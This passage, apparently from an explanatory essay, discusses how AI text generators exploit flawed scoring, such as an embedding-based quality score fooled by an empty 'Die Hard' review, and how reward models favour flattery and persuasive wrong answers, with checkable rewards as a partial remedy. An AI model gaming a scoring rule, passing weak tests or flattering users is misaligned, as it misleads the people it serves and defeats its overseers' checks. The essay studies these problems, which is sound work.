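An earlier version used a flawed quality score. Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback* describes a search for varied reviews of the film *Die Hard*. The program measured quality by how closely a text's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, matched that of the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'". After 500 steps, one of the elite samples read "This is review for the movie Die Hard", which matched the phrase very well but said nothing about the film.

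The grid didn't prevent this because each niche still kept whatever scored highest. In a larger grid of 400 niches, the method's total score was 136, against 42 for ordinary sampling, but texts that exploit the scoring rule would also raise that total. Bradley and colleagues later asked a language model directly whether a text was a good example of its kind, and found that scores based on embeddings were more prone to exploitation than the model's answers.

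The method also needs many more samples as the number of traits grows. Ten divisions for each of three traits make 1,000 niches, and the search has to fill them all. A writer looking for ideas may welcome hundreds of different stories, but a chatbot usually has to send one answer. If it sends the elite sample that users approve of most, they will still get the agreeable false answer.

### Checking the outcome

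On some tasks, a developer can select samples by their results rather than by people's approval. A program can run code, compare an answer with a known solution or check a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a check rewards a wrong answer, the check is faulty. The developer can then correct it. But a reward model that favours flattery may be predicting people's preferences accurately, so there may be no error to fix.

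Checkable rewards have stronger evidence behind them than most of the other remedies, because people judged the results in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding only correctness increased the persuasiveness of wrong answers far less than the other rewards did. The same experiment also showed the danger of a weak check, with a programming reward that required a program to pass only the two simplest tests.

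More tests would have made that reward harder to exploit, but someone would have had to write and run them. A program can't test many other qualities. For example, it can check whether a comment on a poem mentions the faulty rhyme, but not whether the comment was kind enough for the beginner to keep writing.
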